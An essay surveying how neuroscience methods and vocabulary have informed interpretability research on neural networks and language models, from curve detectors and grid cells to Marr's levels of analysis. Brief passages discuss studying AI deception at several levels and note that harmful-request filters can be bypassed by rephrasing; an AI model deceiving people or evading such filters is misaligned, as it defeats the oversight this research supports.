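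Artificial activations can test a dictionary but not a claim about how a network computes. To test such a claim, researchers can build a network that carries out a known algorithm. In 2023, a team at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one for sorting a list, into the weights of a transformer. Suppose the program uses six attention heads and a method identifies eight, of which five are correct. The method has found five-sixths of the real circuit, and three-eighths of the heads it identified are wrong. Nobody can calculate either number for GPT-2. Failure on a compiled network is a serious problem for a method, but compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a trained model.

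In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing the methods of neuroscience on trained networks, even though nobody knows what algorithms these networks use. Lindsay prefers the networks to a microprocessor because they share more basic properties with brains, such as many simple units that work in parallel and add up weighted inputs. Some methods still wouldn't apply. For example, most artificial networks have no noise of their own, so studying how noise is correlated between units would be pointless.

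Lindsay regards the lack of a known answer as an advantage. Researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, and test systems with simple mechanisms favour methods that find simple mechanisms. Lindsay would judge a method by whether it leads to predictions that further experiments confirm, using four grades:

1. The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
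2. They suggest an idea, but not one precise enough to act on.
3. They lead to a specific new experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the idea.

Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy pictures, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and to the noise. If this separation is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate. If accuracy falls, the analysis is plausible but wrong. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, since otherwise readers would see mainly the successes.

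A confirmed prediction is weaker evidence for an explanation than a match with a known algorithm, because a wrong explanation can still predict correctly. But researchers can test predictions on the networks they want to understand, whose algorithms are unknown, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

Lindsay's own team has tested one of the oldest methods in neuroscience, the search for highly selective cells. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* reports that the team found units in an image network that were active only for certain objects, but that these units were unrelated to the network's overall ability to identify things. By Lindsay's standard, selectivity led to a specific experiment, but the experiment did not confirm that selective units matter, at least for overall ability.

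## Where has the analogy with the brain led to sound findings?

Searching for highly selective cells has worked poorly in artificial networks, but other methods from neuroscience have worked much better. For example, the dictionaries that interpretability researchers now use are based on sparse coding. In such cases, the analogy may have supplied a method, a hypothesis about the network or only a name, and it deserves a different amount of credit for each.

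### Curve detectors

InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, has ten units in one early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these units detect curves.

| Argument | What the researchers found | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | When software builds a picture to activate a unit strongly, the picture contains curves | Machine learning |
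| Dataset examples | The photographs that activate a unit most have curves at the expected angle | Visual neuroscience |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate a unit near the expected angle; straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly | Visual neuroscience |
| Joint tuning | As a picture rotates, one unit becomes inactive and the next becomes active | Visual neuroscience |
| Implementation | The weights from earlier units amount to a procedure for detecting curves | Reading the weights |
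| Use | Later units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as expected | Reading the weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Units with weights that the researchers set by hand behave much like the originals | Writing the weights |

A physiologist with an electrode could use the three methods from neuroscience, but nobody could use the last three on a brain because they require reading or setting the strength of each connection.

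In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested a neural network's units with drawings modelled on experiments with curve-detecting cells in animals. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Many of the photographs that most activated one unit showed clocks, so from the photographs alone it could have been a clock detector, but it also responded strongly to drawings of plain arcs.

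This unit was active on only 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and few of the weakly activating patches contained a clear curve. Cammarata sorted more than 800 patches by eye without seeing the activations. To judge how much the weak activations matter, the researchers weighted each level of activation a by how often it occurs:

contribution of level a = a × P(a)

If a unit has an activation of 1 on 10% of patches and 20 on another 1%, the weak activations contribute 0.1 to its average output and the strong ones 0.2, so two-thirds of its total output comes from the strong ones. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the real unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, because pictures of what had excited the unit showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This reasoning is partly circular because it uses the network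 to decide what counts as a curve. The drawings avoid this problem because the researchers knew what they had drawn.

The weights show how the units work. Smaller curve detectors in the previous layer excite a unit where they match the direction of its preferred curve, and inhibit it where they have the opposite orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network by hand on this plan, and its units responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and angles. This is strong evidence that they understood the main mechanism. Many smaller weights remain unexplained, though, and barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

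Neuroscience contributed three of the methods and a reasonable guess, since physiologists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the network resembling a brain. The cat and car unit shows why several kinds of evidence are useful. Olah and colleagues ruled out a shared feature because feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but Cammarata now proposes that the shared feature is a V shape.

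### A detector that nobody expected

Fur and gravel have a high spatial frequency, meaning that light and dark alternate over short distances, while a blurred background has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1, in the layer before the curve detectors, that respond when one side of their receptive field has a high frequency and the other a low one. The researchers found these units unexpectedly while cataloguing the model's early layers. A typical picture that activates one shows a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. The units also respond to the change from a music player's brushed metal to its shiny screen, so they don't simply detect the edges of objects.

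In the weights, the researchers found two groups of earlier units, one for fine texture and one for smooth areas. Every detector combines the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement. If H and L are the responses of the fine and smooth groups on each side, a detector that prefers fine detail on the left computes roughly:

a = ReLU(H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

A picture with fine texture everywhere produces an output of zero, because the two sides cancel. Rotating the arrangement produces a detector for another angle. Of the twenty units in the next layer that draw most heavily on these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. The researchers found similar units in three other networks, all about 30% of the way through the layers.

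The tuning curves again came from neuroscience, but this time the hypothesis didn't. Olah and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that researchers might instead draw inferences about brains from artificial networks. They wrote that if artificial networks could predict an unknown feature that biologists later found, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

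### Similar cells in the mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found cells with a similar arrangement in the primary visual cortex of mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they asked how much a picture can change while a cell continues to respond strongly.

1. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of cells.
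2. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict each cell's responses. Across 33,714 cells in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after an allowance for noise in the recordings.
3. They used these networks to construct the most exciting picture for each cell, along with twenty others. The twenty had to differ from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response.
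4. They showed the pictures to the same cells in the living mice.

The third step is much like feature visualisation of artificial networks. Nobody can calculate how changing each pixel would affect a real cell, but this is easy to calculate for a network that predicts the cell's responses.

In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied pictures produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting picture. As a control, Ding and colleagues randomly altered the most exciting picture, keeping the results closer to it than any of the varied pictures were. These controls produced only 55% of the response to the varied pictures.

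Many cells have a receptive field with two parts. One part responds most to a particular pattern in a fixed place, while the other responds to almost any patch of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues tested this by building new pictures on two rival assumptions. Pictures built for a two-part field produced 86% of the response to the varied pictures, compared with 31% for pictures built for a field that tolerates shifts everywhere.

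In about 77% of cells, the part that tolerated shifts preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part. The researchers then created pictures of striped regions and used their networks to predict which ones each cell would prefer. The networks predicted that 99% of 1,200 cells would prefer a picture with a boundary between two kinds of stripe, most often kinds that differed in frequency. These predictions need more caution than the tests in living mice, because the networks might have their own bias towards such boundaries.

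Ding and colleagues write that the two-part arrangement "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and that it may be common to biological and artificial vision. They don't present their study as a test of a prediction from artificial networks, and their method wasn't designed to find any particular pattern. The match is inexact, because the mouse cells are sensitive to which texture they see, whereas the network's detectors respond to fine detail in general. Replacing a mouse cell's preferred texture with another cell's reduced the response to 74%. The two projects also had some contact, as Sophia Sanborn, one of the study's many authors, had discussed connections with neuroscience with Olah and colleagues. This is still one of the better parallels between networks and brains, because the mouse experiments could easily have shown a different arrangement.

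Ding and colleagues also examined wiring, using a detailed reconstruction of part of a mouse's cortex. They scored each cell by how varied the pictures that excited it were, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving cell scored an average of 0.16 higher than the sending cell, compared with a difference of 0.14 in nearby unconnected pairs. This supports Hubel and Wiesel's idea that tolerant cells combine the outputs of less tolerant ones, but it is much less than working out a cell's procedure from its inputs, as researchers could with the curve detectors.

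### Looking for a language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a whole experiment. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas with a short test, called a localizer, that compares brain activity for sentences with activity for lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve words long. For every unit, they calculated:

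t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation on the two kinds of text. They gave the name "language units" to the 1% of the model's units with the highest t.

Setting these units to zero impaired the models' language. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" correctly, but without its language units it mostly repeated "fool". It could still finish the sentence after losing the same number of random units. Across ten models, removing the top 0.125% of units had an effect of 0.8 standard deviations on language tests, compared with 0.1 for random units. The language units also responded much as human language areas do, most strongly to sentences and most weakly to scrambled non-words.

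*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that zero ablation can damage a model for unrelated reasons, and that the localizer may have picked out a few outliers. This worry is serious here because the "units" are coordinates of the residual stream after each block, and a few of these coordinates have unusual values in trained models. The formula doesn't favour activations just for being large, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten leaves t unchanged. Still, random units are a weak comparison, and it would be better to remove other units whose activations are typically just as large.

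The word "language" raises another problem. People who lose the brain's language areas can often still calculate and reason, which is one reason to consider those areas specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't show the same separation in models, because a model that can't understand text can't do any task given in words. They found coordinates that matter far more than most for handling text, but didn't show that models have a separate language system.

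Localizers for other abilities were less successful. In most models, removing the units that a localizer picked out for difficult reasoning, or for understanding other people's beliefs, did no more specific damage than removing random units. A follow-up, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), looked for units that respond to particular points of grammar. Removing the top 1% reduced performance on those points by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Some points of grammar activated the same units more consistently than others, but this didn't predict how much damage removing them did.

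### Counting characters

A model that continues a text with lines of a fixed width has to start a new line when the next word won't fit, although nothing in its input gives the number of characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found ten learned features that track how many characters the line already has, each active over a certain range, such as 35–55 or 45–65. They compared these features to place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular place. Other features become active near the end of a line, and the researchers compared them to boundary cells, which are active at a certain distance from a wall.

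As the count increases, the model's activations move along a curve that lies mostly in six dimensions. A curve is more useful than a straight line because attention heads compare vectors using dot products. Suppose the model stores the current count i as a point on a circle at angle θ × i, and the line width k as a point at angle θ × k. If a head rotates the first point by a further θ × r, the dot product is:

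cos(θ × (k − i − r))

This product is largest when exactly r characters remain. If the model stored each number as a length along a single direction, the product would be i × k, which has no peak near the end of the line of text. The real curve is more twisted than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that turn one curve to line up with the other in this way. Several heads with different offsets together measure the remaining space.

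This account was well tested. Removing the dimensions that contain the curve had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activations for one count with those for another changed where the model broke the line. The researchers also noticed that some counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. As they predicted, inserting it into ordinary text diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

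The comparison with place cells seems to have contributed little to the discovery of the counting mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching with little success, and found it only after looking at an attribution graph. They say the analogies are imperfect, and none of their main evidence depends on them. The features look unusually stable, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in other models, but also that automatic feature descriptions often miss the features' role in counting.

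### Grid cells in trained networks

A grid cell is active whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help animals work out where they are from their own movements, a process called path integration. In 2018, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in recurrent networks they had trained on this task, as did Cueva and Wei in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. The results suggested that grid cells are a good solution to path integration that both brains and networks find.

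Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, challenged this by training networks with many designs and settings. Almost all learned path integration, but hardly any developed grid-like units unless the researchers chose the network's target output to produce them. The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) describes two of the changes that made the grids disappear, even though the network could still do the task. One was training the network to output its position as coordinates, and the other was training it to reproduce the activity of more realistic simulated place cells.

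The targets that do produce grids include simulated place cells with a ring of reduced activity around their preferred place. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why these matter. Such a cell's response is a narrow bell curve minus a wide one. If the two have widths σ₁ and σ₂ and the same total volume, the strength of the response at spatial frequency k is proportional to:

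exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is zero when k is zero and almost zero when k is large, so it peaks in between. For widths of 1 and 2, the peak corresponds to a pattern that repeats about every 6.5 units of distance. A network that has to reproduce these cells does best by representing that spacing strongly, and the rule that activity can't be negative then favours hexagons. A plain bell curve has no such peak, so the choice of target built in a preferred spacing, intentionally or not.

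Defenders of the trained networks published a reply about when and why grid cells appear in them, and two further rebuttals followed. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for carefully tuned settings is a fatal objection, since the brain could have those settings. They think the ringed place cells are the more serious problem, because plain bell curves fit real place cells better. Networks trained only to encode position also produce grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, a pattern experimenters have not seen in animals. Training them on path integration as well can correct this.

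Biology provides much better evidence that grid cells support path integration. In one experiment, removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the animals became worse at path integration. In circuit models of path integration, cells that respond to both position and direction connect to grid cells whose lattice is shifted slightly in that direction. Connections estimated from recordings fit this pattern. The groups working in 2018 may therefore have been right about what grid cells do, although their networks were weak evidence for it.

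### What the sound findings share

The 2018 networks were supposed to resemble the brain, and researchers can often produce a resemblance by adjusting a design until one appears. If one setting in fifty produces grids, a researcher who tries all fifty and reports only that one has mainly shown that they tried enough settings. In the sounder studies, researchers predicted results they couldn't adjust afterwards, such as how a living mouse's cells would respond to a new picture, or how "@@" would affect a line break.

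Researchers studying curve detectors also combined methods with different weaknesses. Drawings can separate curves from clocks more easily than photographs can, and the weights may reveal whether the unit also responds to stimuli the drawings didn't cover. The evidence for language units is less varied. AlKhamissi and colleagues made a prediction that could have failed, but their evidence that the units matter comes mainly from setting activations to zero, so a single objection to that method puts much of their conclusion in doubt. Replacing the activations with realistic values from other sentences would be a useful next test.

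## Should researchers keep the neuroscience vocabulary?

The evidence for curve detectors consists of drawings, weights and a working replacement, and would be just as strong if nobody had called a unit a neuron. Solinsky and Pakhomov think the word "neuron" did harm. But much of the published debate is about the ideas and methods that came with such words, and several researchers want to borrow more from neuroscience.

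### Borrowing the corrections as well

Hu and colleagues think interpretability has been repeating the history of neuroscience. Neuroscientists first asked what they could explain with selective cells, such as those that respond to faces. They later asked separately what information a population of cells carries, how the population organises it, how it changes from one stage to the next, and which of that information other cells use. Researchers studying image networks also started with selective units, and only later found that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. On this view, the problem is that interpretability researchers adopted the vocabulary of neuroscience before they adopted its later corrections.

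Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, make a similar complaint about the word "mechanism". Philosophers of science use it to mean a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a behaviour, but many interpretability studies stop at finding a part that affects the output. Neuroscientists, similarly, had long known which brain areas are involved in processing speech, but they understood each area's job much better once they had worked out what steps the task might require.

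A complete map isn't enough either. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map by itself doesn't explain how the worm behaves (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024).

Both papers recommend the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for vision. He and colleagues illustrate them with a supermarket cash register:

1. At the computational level, we ask what the system does and why. The register adds numbers.
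2. At the algorithmic level, we ask how it represents its inputs and what steps it follows. It might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry.
3. At the implementation level, we ask which physical parts carry out the steps. They might be gears or a silicon chip.

The levels are partly independent, since gears and chips can both follow the decimal method, and a chip could add in binary instead. When everything works, nobody can tell from the totals which method a register uses. But if a fault makes it lose every carry, the mistake reveals the algorithm, because for 47 + 38 a decimal register shows 75 instead of 85, while a binary one shows 9. Williams and colleagues note more generally that patterns of breakdown can be signatures of particular algorithms, so researchers who study a model's internals shouldn't neglect its behaviour.

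He and colleagues apply the levels to deception. At the computational level, they would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what lying achieves. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce an answer. Only the implementation level concerns particular layers, units and heads, yet they judge that most research has been done there. This is a serious gap, because nobody can estimate how often a "deception" feature is active in deceptive answers without first deciding which answers are deceptive.

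Marr's levels don't supply the answers, though. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that anyone can call a network's vectors its representations and its whole calculation its algorithm. Those labels fit every network, so they don't explain how any particular one works. Davies and Khakzar take their own terms from cognitive science and separate semantic interpretation (which properties a model represents and uses) from algorithmic interpretation (what operations it performs on them).

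Their distinction helps catch a common mistake. In one influential argument, researchers concluded from the accuracy of probes at different layers of the model BERT that it recognises surface features of a text first, then grammar, then meaning. Probe accuracy is evidence about what someone can read from each layer, but it doesn't measure the order of BERT's operations.

### Six questions about a stored fact

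Hu and colleagues turn the lessons of both fields into five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. These can be applied to a well-known claim from 2022. Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing and the editing method ROME, concluded that GPT models store facts in their middle feed-forward layers, which retrieve them when the model processes the words that name the subject. Their evidence included experiments like the one with the Space Needle, in which restoring a few layers' activations brought back the answer "Seattle".

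| Question based on Hu and colleagues' principles | What we know about the claim |
|---|---|
| How much depends on the measurement? | Researchers added noise to the prompt and restored several layers at once; patching results can change with the kind of damage and the measure of success |
| Is this the right object to study? | The evidence concerns groups of layers, so the fact could depend on a few units or on a pattern spread across layers |
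| Does the model use the information? | Restoring it changes the answer, which is better evidence than a probe gives, but only in a damaged run |
| What role does the part play? | Storing a fact, retrieving it and passing it on could all produce the same tracing result |
| How do the parts work together? | Tracing doesn't show how later layers get from the subject to the answer |
| What stays the same elsewhere? | A general claim about facts needs tests on other subjects, wordings and models |

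The model's design narrows down the role, because each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the layers working on "Needle" must do exactly the same thing as they would if the sentence continued "opened in the year". So these layers might add a collection of facts about the tower, but something later has to pick out Seattle as the answer.

Vilas and colleagues describe a candidate algorithm that a model could use to recall a whole fact. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. Given the first two, the model has to supply the third. The subject and the relation each raise the scores of the attributes associated with them, and the model outputs the attribute with the highest total. If "Space Needle" adds 2 each to the scores of Seattle, tower and 1962, and "in the city of" adds 2 each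 to Seattle, Rome and Paris, the model outputs Seattle, which has a total of 4.

This could be tested by asking what year the Space Needle opened. If the scores simply add up, the Space Needle should still raise the score of "Seattle" by 2. If later attention heads extract only what the question asks for, "Seattle" should gain little or nothing. Vilas and colleagues also allow for a step that responds to the subject and relation together, so the experiment would measure how much each mechanism contributes.

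They suggest that feed-forward layers could carry out the retrieval with pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key detects a pattern, such as the subject's name, and the value adds associated information. If so, the weights should contain keys that match "Space Needle" strongly, and the values paired with them should raise the scores of the tower's attributes, more than in an untrained model. They want such tests to be severe, meaning that a test would probably fail if the proposed mechanism were absent.

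Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly predicts where an edit will succeed. Vilas and colleagues think that if researchers had first worked out the steps of recall, they might have described the role of these layers more accurately and correctly predicted where edits would succeed. That is possible, but a better account of recall would also have to explain why ROME succeeded at nearly every layer.

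None of the six questions contains vocabulary specific to neuroscience. For most of the principles, Hu and colleagues give one example from brains and another from networks, and lessons from failed inferences carry over between the two. They also warn about inferences from models to the outside world, a warning that would have helped researchers in the early work on grid cells in trained networks. A mechanism found in a model is a source of hypotheses about the world, and confirming them takes independent evidence.

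### Doubts about the tools in both fields

The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives a less hopeful view of borrowing. It describes neuroscience and AI research exchanging aims. Neuroscientists increasingly try to predict brain activity, for example with Brain-Score, which ranks models by how well they predict neural responses. AI researchers increasingly look for causal explanations, using or reinventing neuroscience methods. The essay argues that neither trend will lead to understanding on its own.

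Its example is L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels. The drug can also cause headaches, so software might use patients' headaches to predict whose symptoms had improved. But if a doctor treats the headaches with a painkiller, the improvement should remain. A causal explanation has to be based on relations that still hold after interventions like this.

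According to the essay, the tools for finding such relations are weak in both fields. Its evidence includes proofs that finding circuits can be intractable and illusions that patching can create. It adds that a simplified summary of a network's activity can work well on the data used to make it but fail on other kinds of data.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and the output is x + 5y. On the researcher's data, x varies evenly between −10 and 10, and y between −0.1 and 0.1. A standard method for finding the main direction of variation will keep x and drop y, because x accounts for 99.99% of the variation. Predictions from x alone are never wrong by more than 0.5 on this data, but they are wrong by 20 on an unusual input where y is 4. This problem should worry anyone who wants to know how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, and renaming the activations wouldn't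 fix it.

The essay concludes that people in both fields should hesitate before relying on these tools. It leaves open whether circuit mapping adequately explains deep learning, or even brains, and puts both questions to eight neuroscientists. Other neuroscientists have also become less confident in mechanistic explanation. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) observes that many complex behaviours have resisted it, and suggests that understanding them may require a new idea of what understanding is.

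These doubts seem more damaging to research on brains than on networks. Researchers exposed the patching illusion in GPT-2 small by patching the whole layer and comparing the results. Nobody can run the equivalent check on a living brain. According to the essay, AI researchers have recognised these problems, while neuroscientists mostly haven't discussed them.

Chris Olah asked neuroscientists for help in 2026, in a keynote by video to Cosyne, a neuroscience conference in Lisbon with 1,366 attendees. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, an attendee's account, he argued that brains and language models both have neurons. He also argued that language models are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand them, they probably can't understand the brain.

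The first point depends heavily on the shared word. If we replace "neurons" with "cells" for brains and "weighted sums" for models, the point gives neuroscientists no particular reason to get involved. The attendee's better reason is that both kinds of system tend to spread information over many units, so some of the same tools apply. The second point is plausible, but it holds only if easier access makes up for any way a brain is better organised than a language model.

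By this account, the talk did not go over well. The audience applauded an openly antagonistic question, and people posted mocking memes in the conference chat. The attendee thought Olah was right on the technical points but had misjudged the audience. Many scientists who mainly wanted to study intelligence have moved to AI, and those who stayed in neuroscience tend to care about animals and brains. The attendee says they are more interested in worm intelligence than in superhuman intelligence. This is one person's impression of one evening, but it suggests that fields with a shared vocabulary can still have different goals.

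### Programs, organisms and gases

Researchers can also draw comparisons from computer science. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. A compiler turns code with named variables into machine instructions without names, and reverse engineers try to recover what the instructions do. In this comparison, the weights are the instructions, the network's design is the processor that runs them, the activations are the memory, and a unit or direction is a variable.

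A program with only 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, too many for anyone to try. A reverse engineer can still understand the program by reading its code, which may be quite short. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does with every possible input, so the comparison suggests that researchers could understand a network without testing every input.

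That conclusion still holds when we replace "program" with its definition, a finite list of instructions that determines an output for each input, but the existence of variables no longer follows. Ordinary software has variables because programmers put them there, whereas training only adjusts weights to reduce an error. Olah argues that interpretability can't succeed unless researchers can divide activations into parts that make sense separately. This is a good reason to look for such parts, but it isn't evidence that they exist. Olah also admits that polysemantic units are a tricky problem for the comparison.

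Calling features "variables" also hides the interference between them. Changing one variable in a program normally leaves the others unchanged. In the layer that stored three features along directions 120 degrees apart, raising one feature by 1 lowers the raw readings of both others by ½.

Olah's essay also reconsiders the definition of a feature. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature. Olah finds this unsatisfactory because a mixture of cars and cats would qualify as much as cars alone. An alternative definition counts as a feature whatever would ideally have its own unit in a network with enough units. This excludes arbitrary mixtures but is hard to check because it depends on what a different network would do.

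Lindsey and colleagues titled their paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The word "biology" leads readers to expect a system that nobody designed part by part, with overlapping mechanisms and many exceptions. It also suggests that the parts have functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts survive. Training somewhat resembles natural selection, since it keeps weight changes that reduce the error. But it adjusts all the weights together, so a unit may exist as a side effect of something else, as some features of organisms do.

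Lindsey and colleagues also liken their tools to a microscope. Two good microscopes show the same cells in the same slide, but sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn some different features, so what researchers see depends partly on the instrument. The comparison to biology also obscures how much easier it is to record and edit a model than an organism.

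Some physicists would rather look for a few quantities that summarise the whole system, as temperature and pressure summarise a gas. For a gas with N molecules in a volume V at temperature T, the pressure is:

P = NkT/V

where k is a constant. Nobody has to follow a single molecule. The formula works because random differences between molecules almost cancel. In a sum over N independent molecules, the typical relative fluctuation is about 1/√N, and for the 10²² or so molecules in a litre of air this is around one part in a hundred billion.

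The parts of a language model depend on one another and do different things. Adding one sentence about Mary made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name far more often. An average over all the model's activations could easily miss the cause, and it could also miss the one strange sentence that bypasses a model's safety training. Physicists also study phase transitions, where a small change has a large effect, as when water freezes. Those ideas may well explain sudden changes during training or as models get larger, but they seem less likely to explain why one particular sentence has such a large effect on a model.

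### Judging a description by its use

Williams and colleagues argue that these comparisons needn't compete. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, so they object to the popular metaphor of carving networks at their joints. In biology, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. Someone explaining a brain region can treat a cell's firing as a simple event, while someone else explains the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both explanations are mechanistic, and neither is more real. For an AI model, which level of explanation matters depends on whether the researcher wants to control the model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

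For some purposes, it hardly seems to matter whether a description matches the network's own organisation, as long as it helps people build safer systems. Suppose a probe recognises harmful requests by picking up words that often occur in them. A company could use the probe as a filter without knowing whether the model relies on the same information.

But the probe could be like the headaches in the L-DOPA example. Changing the activations it reads may not make the model refuse more often, and the filter will fail if users learn to phrase harmful requests in other words. A description can't support interventions or predictions about new situations for long unless it gets some of the causes right. This is why Williams and colleagues include causal understanding in their standard, along with prediction and intervention.

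Calling ablation a lesion helps researchers find decades of work on redundancy and recovery, and a new word would make that work harder to find. Terms borrowed from programs, organisms or gases would bring their own misleading associations. Where a word causes confusion, splitting its meaning may work better than replacing it. Williams and colleagues do this when they separate a feature's content, or what is represented, from its vehicle, or what represents it. Two researchers could then agree that a model represents the Golden Gate Bridge but disagree about whether the vehicle is a unit, a direction or something larger.
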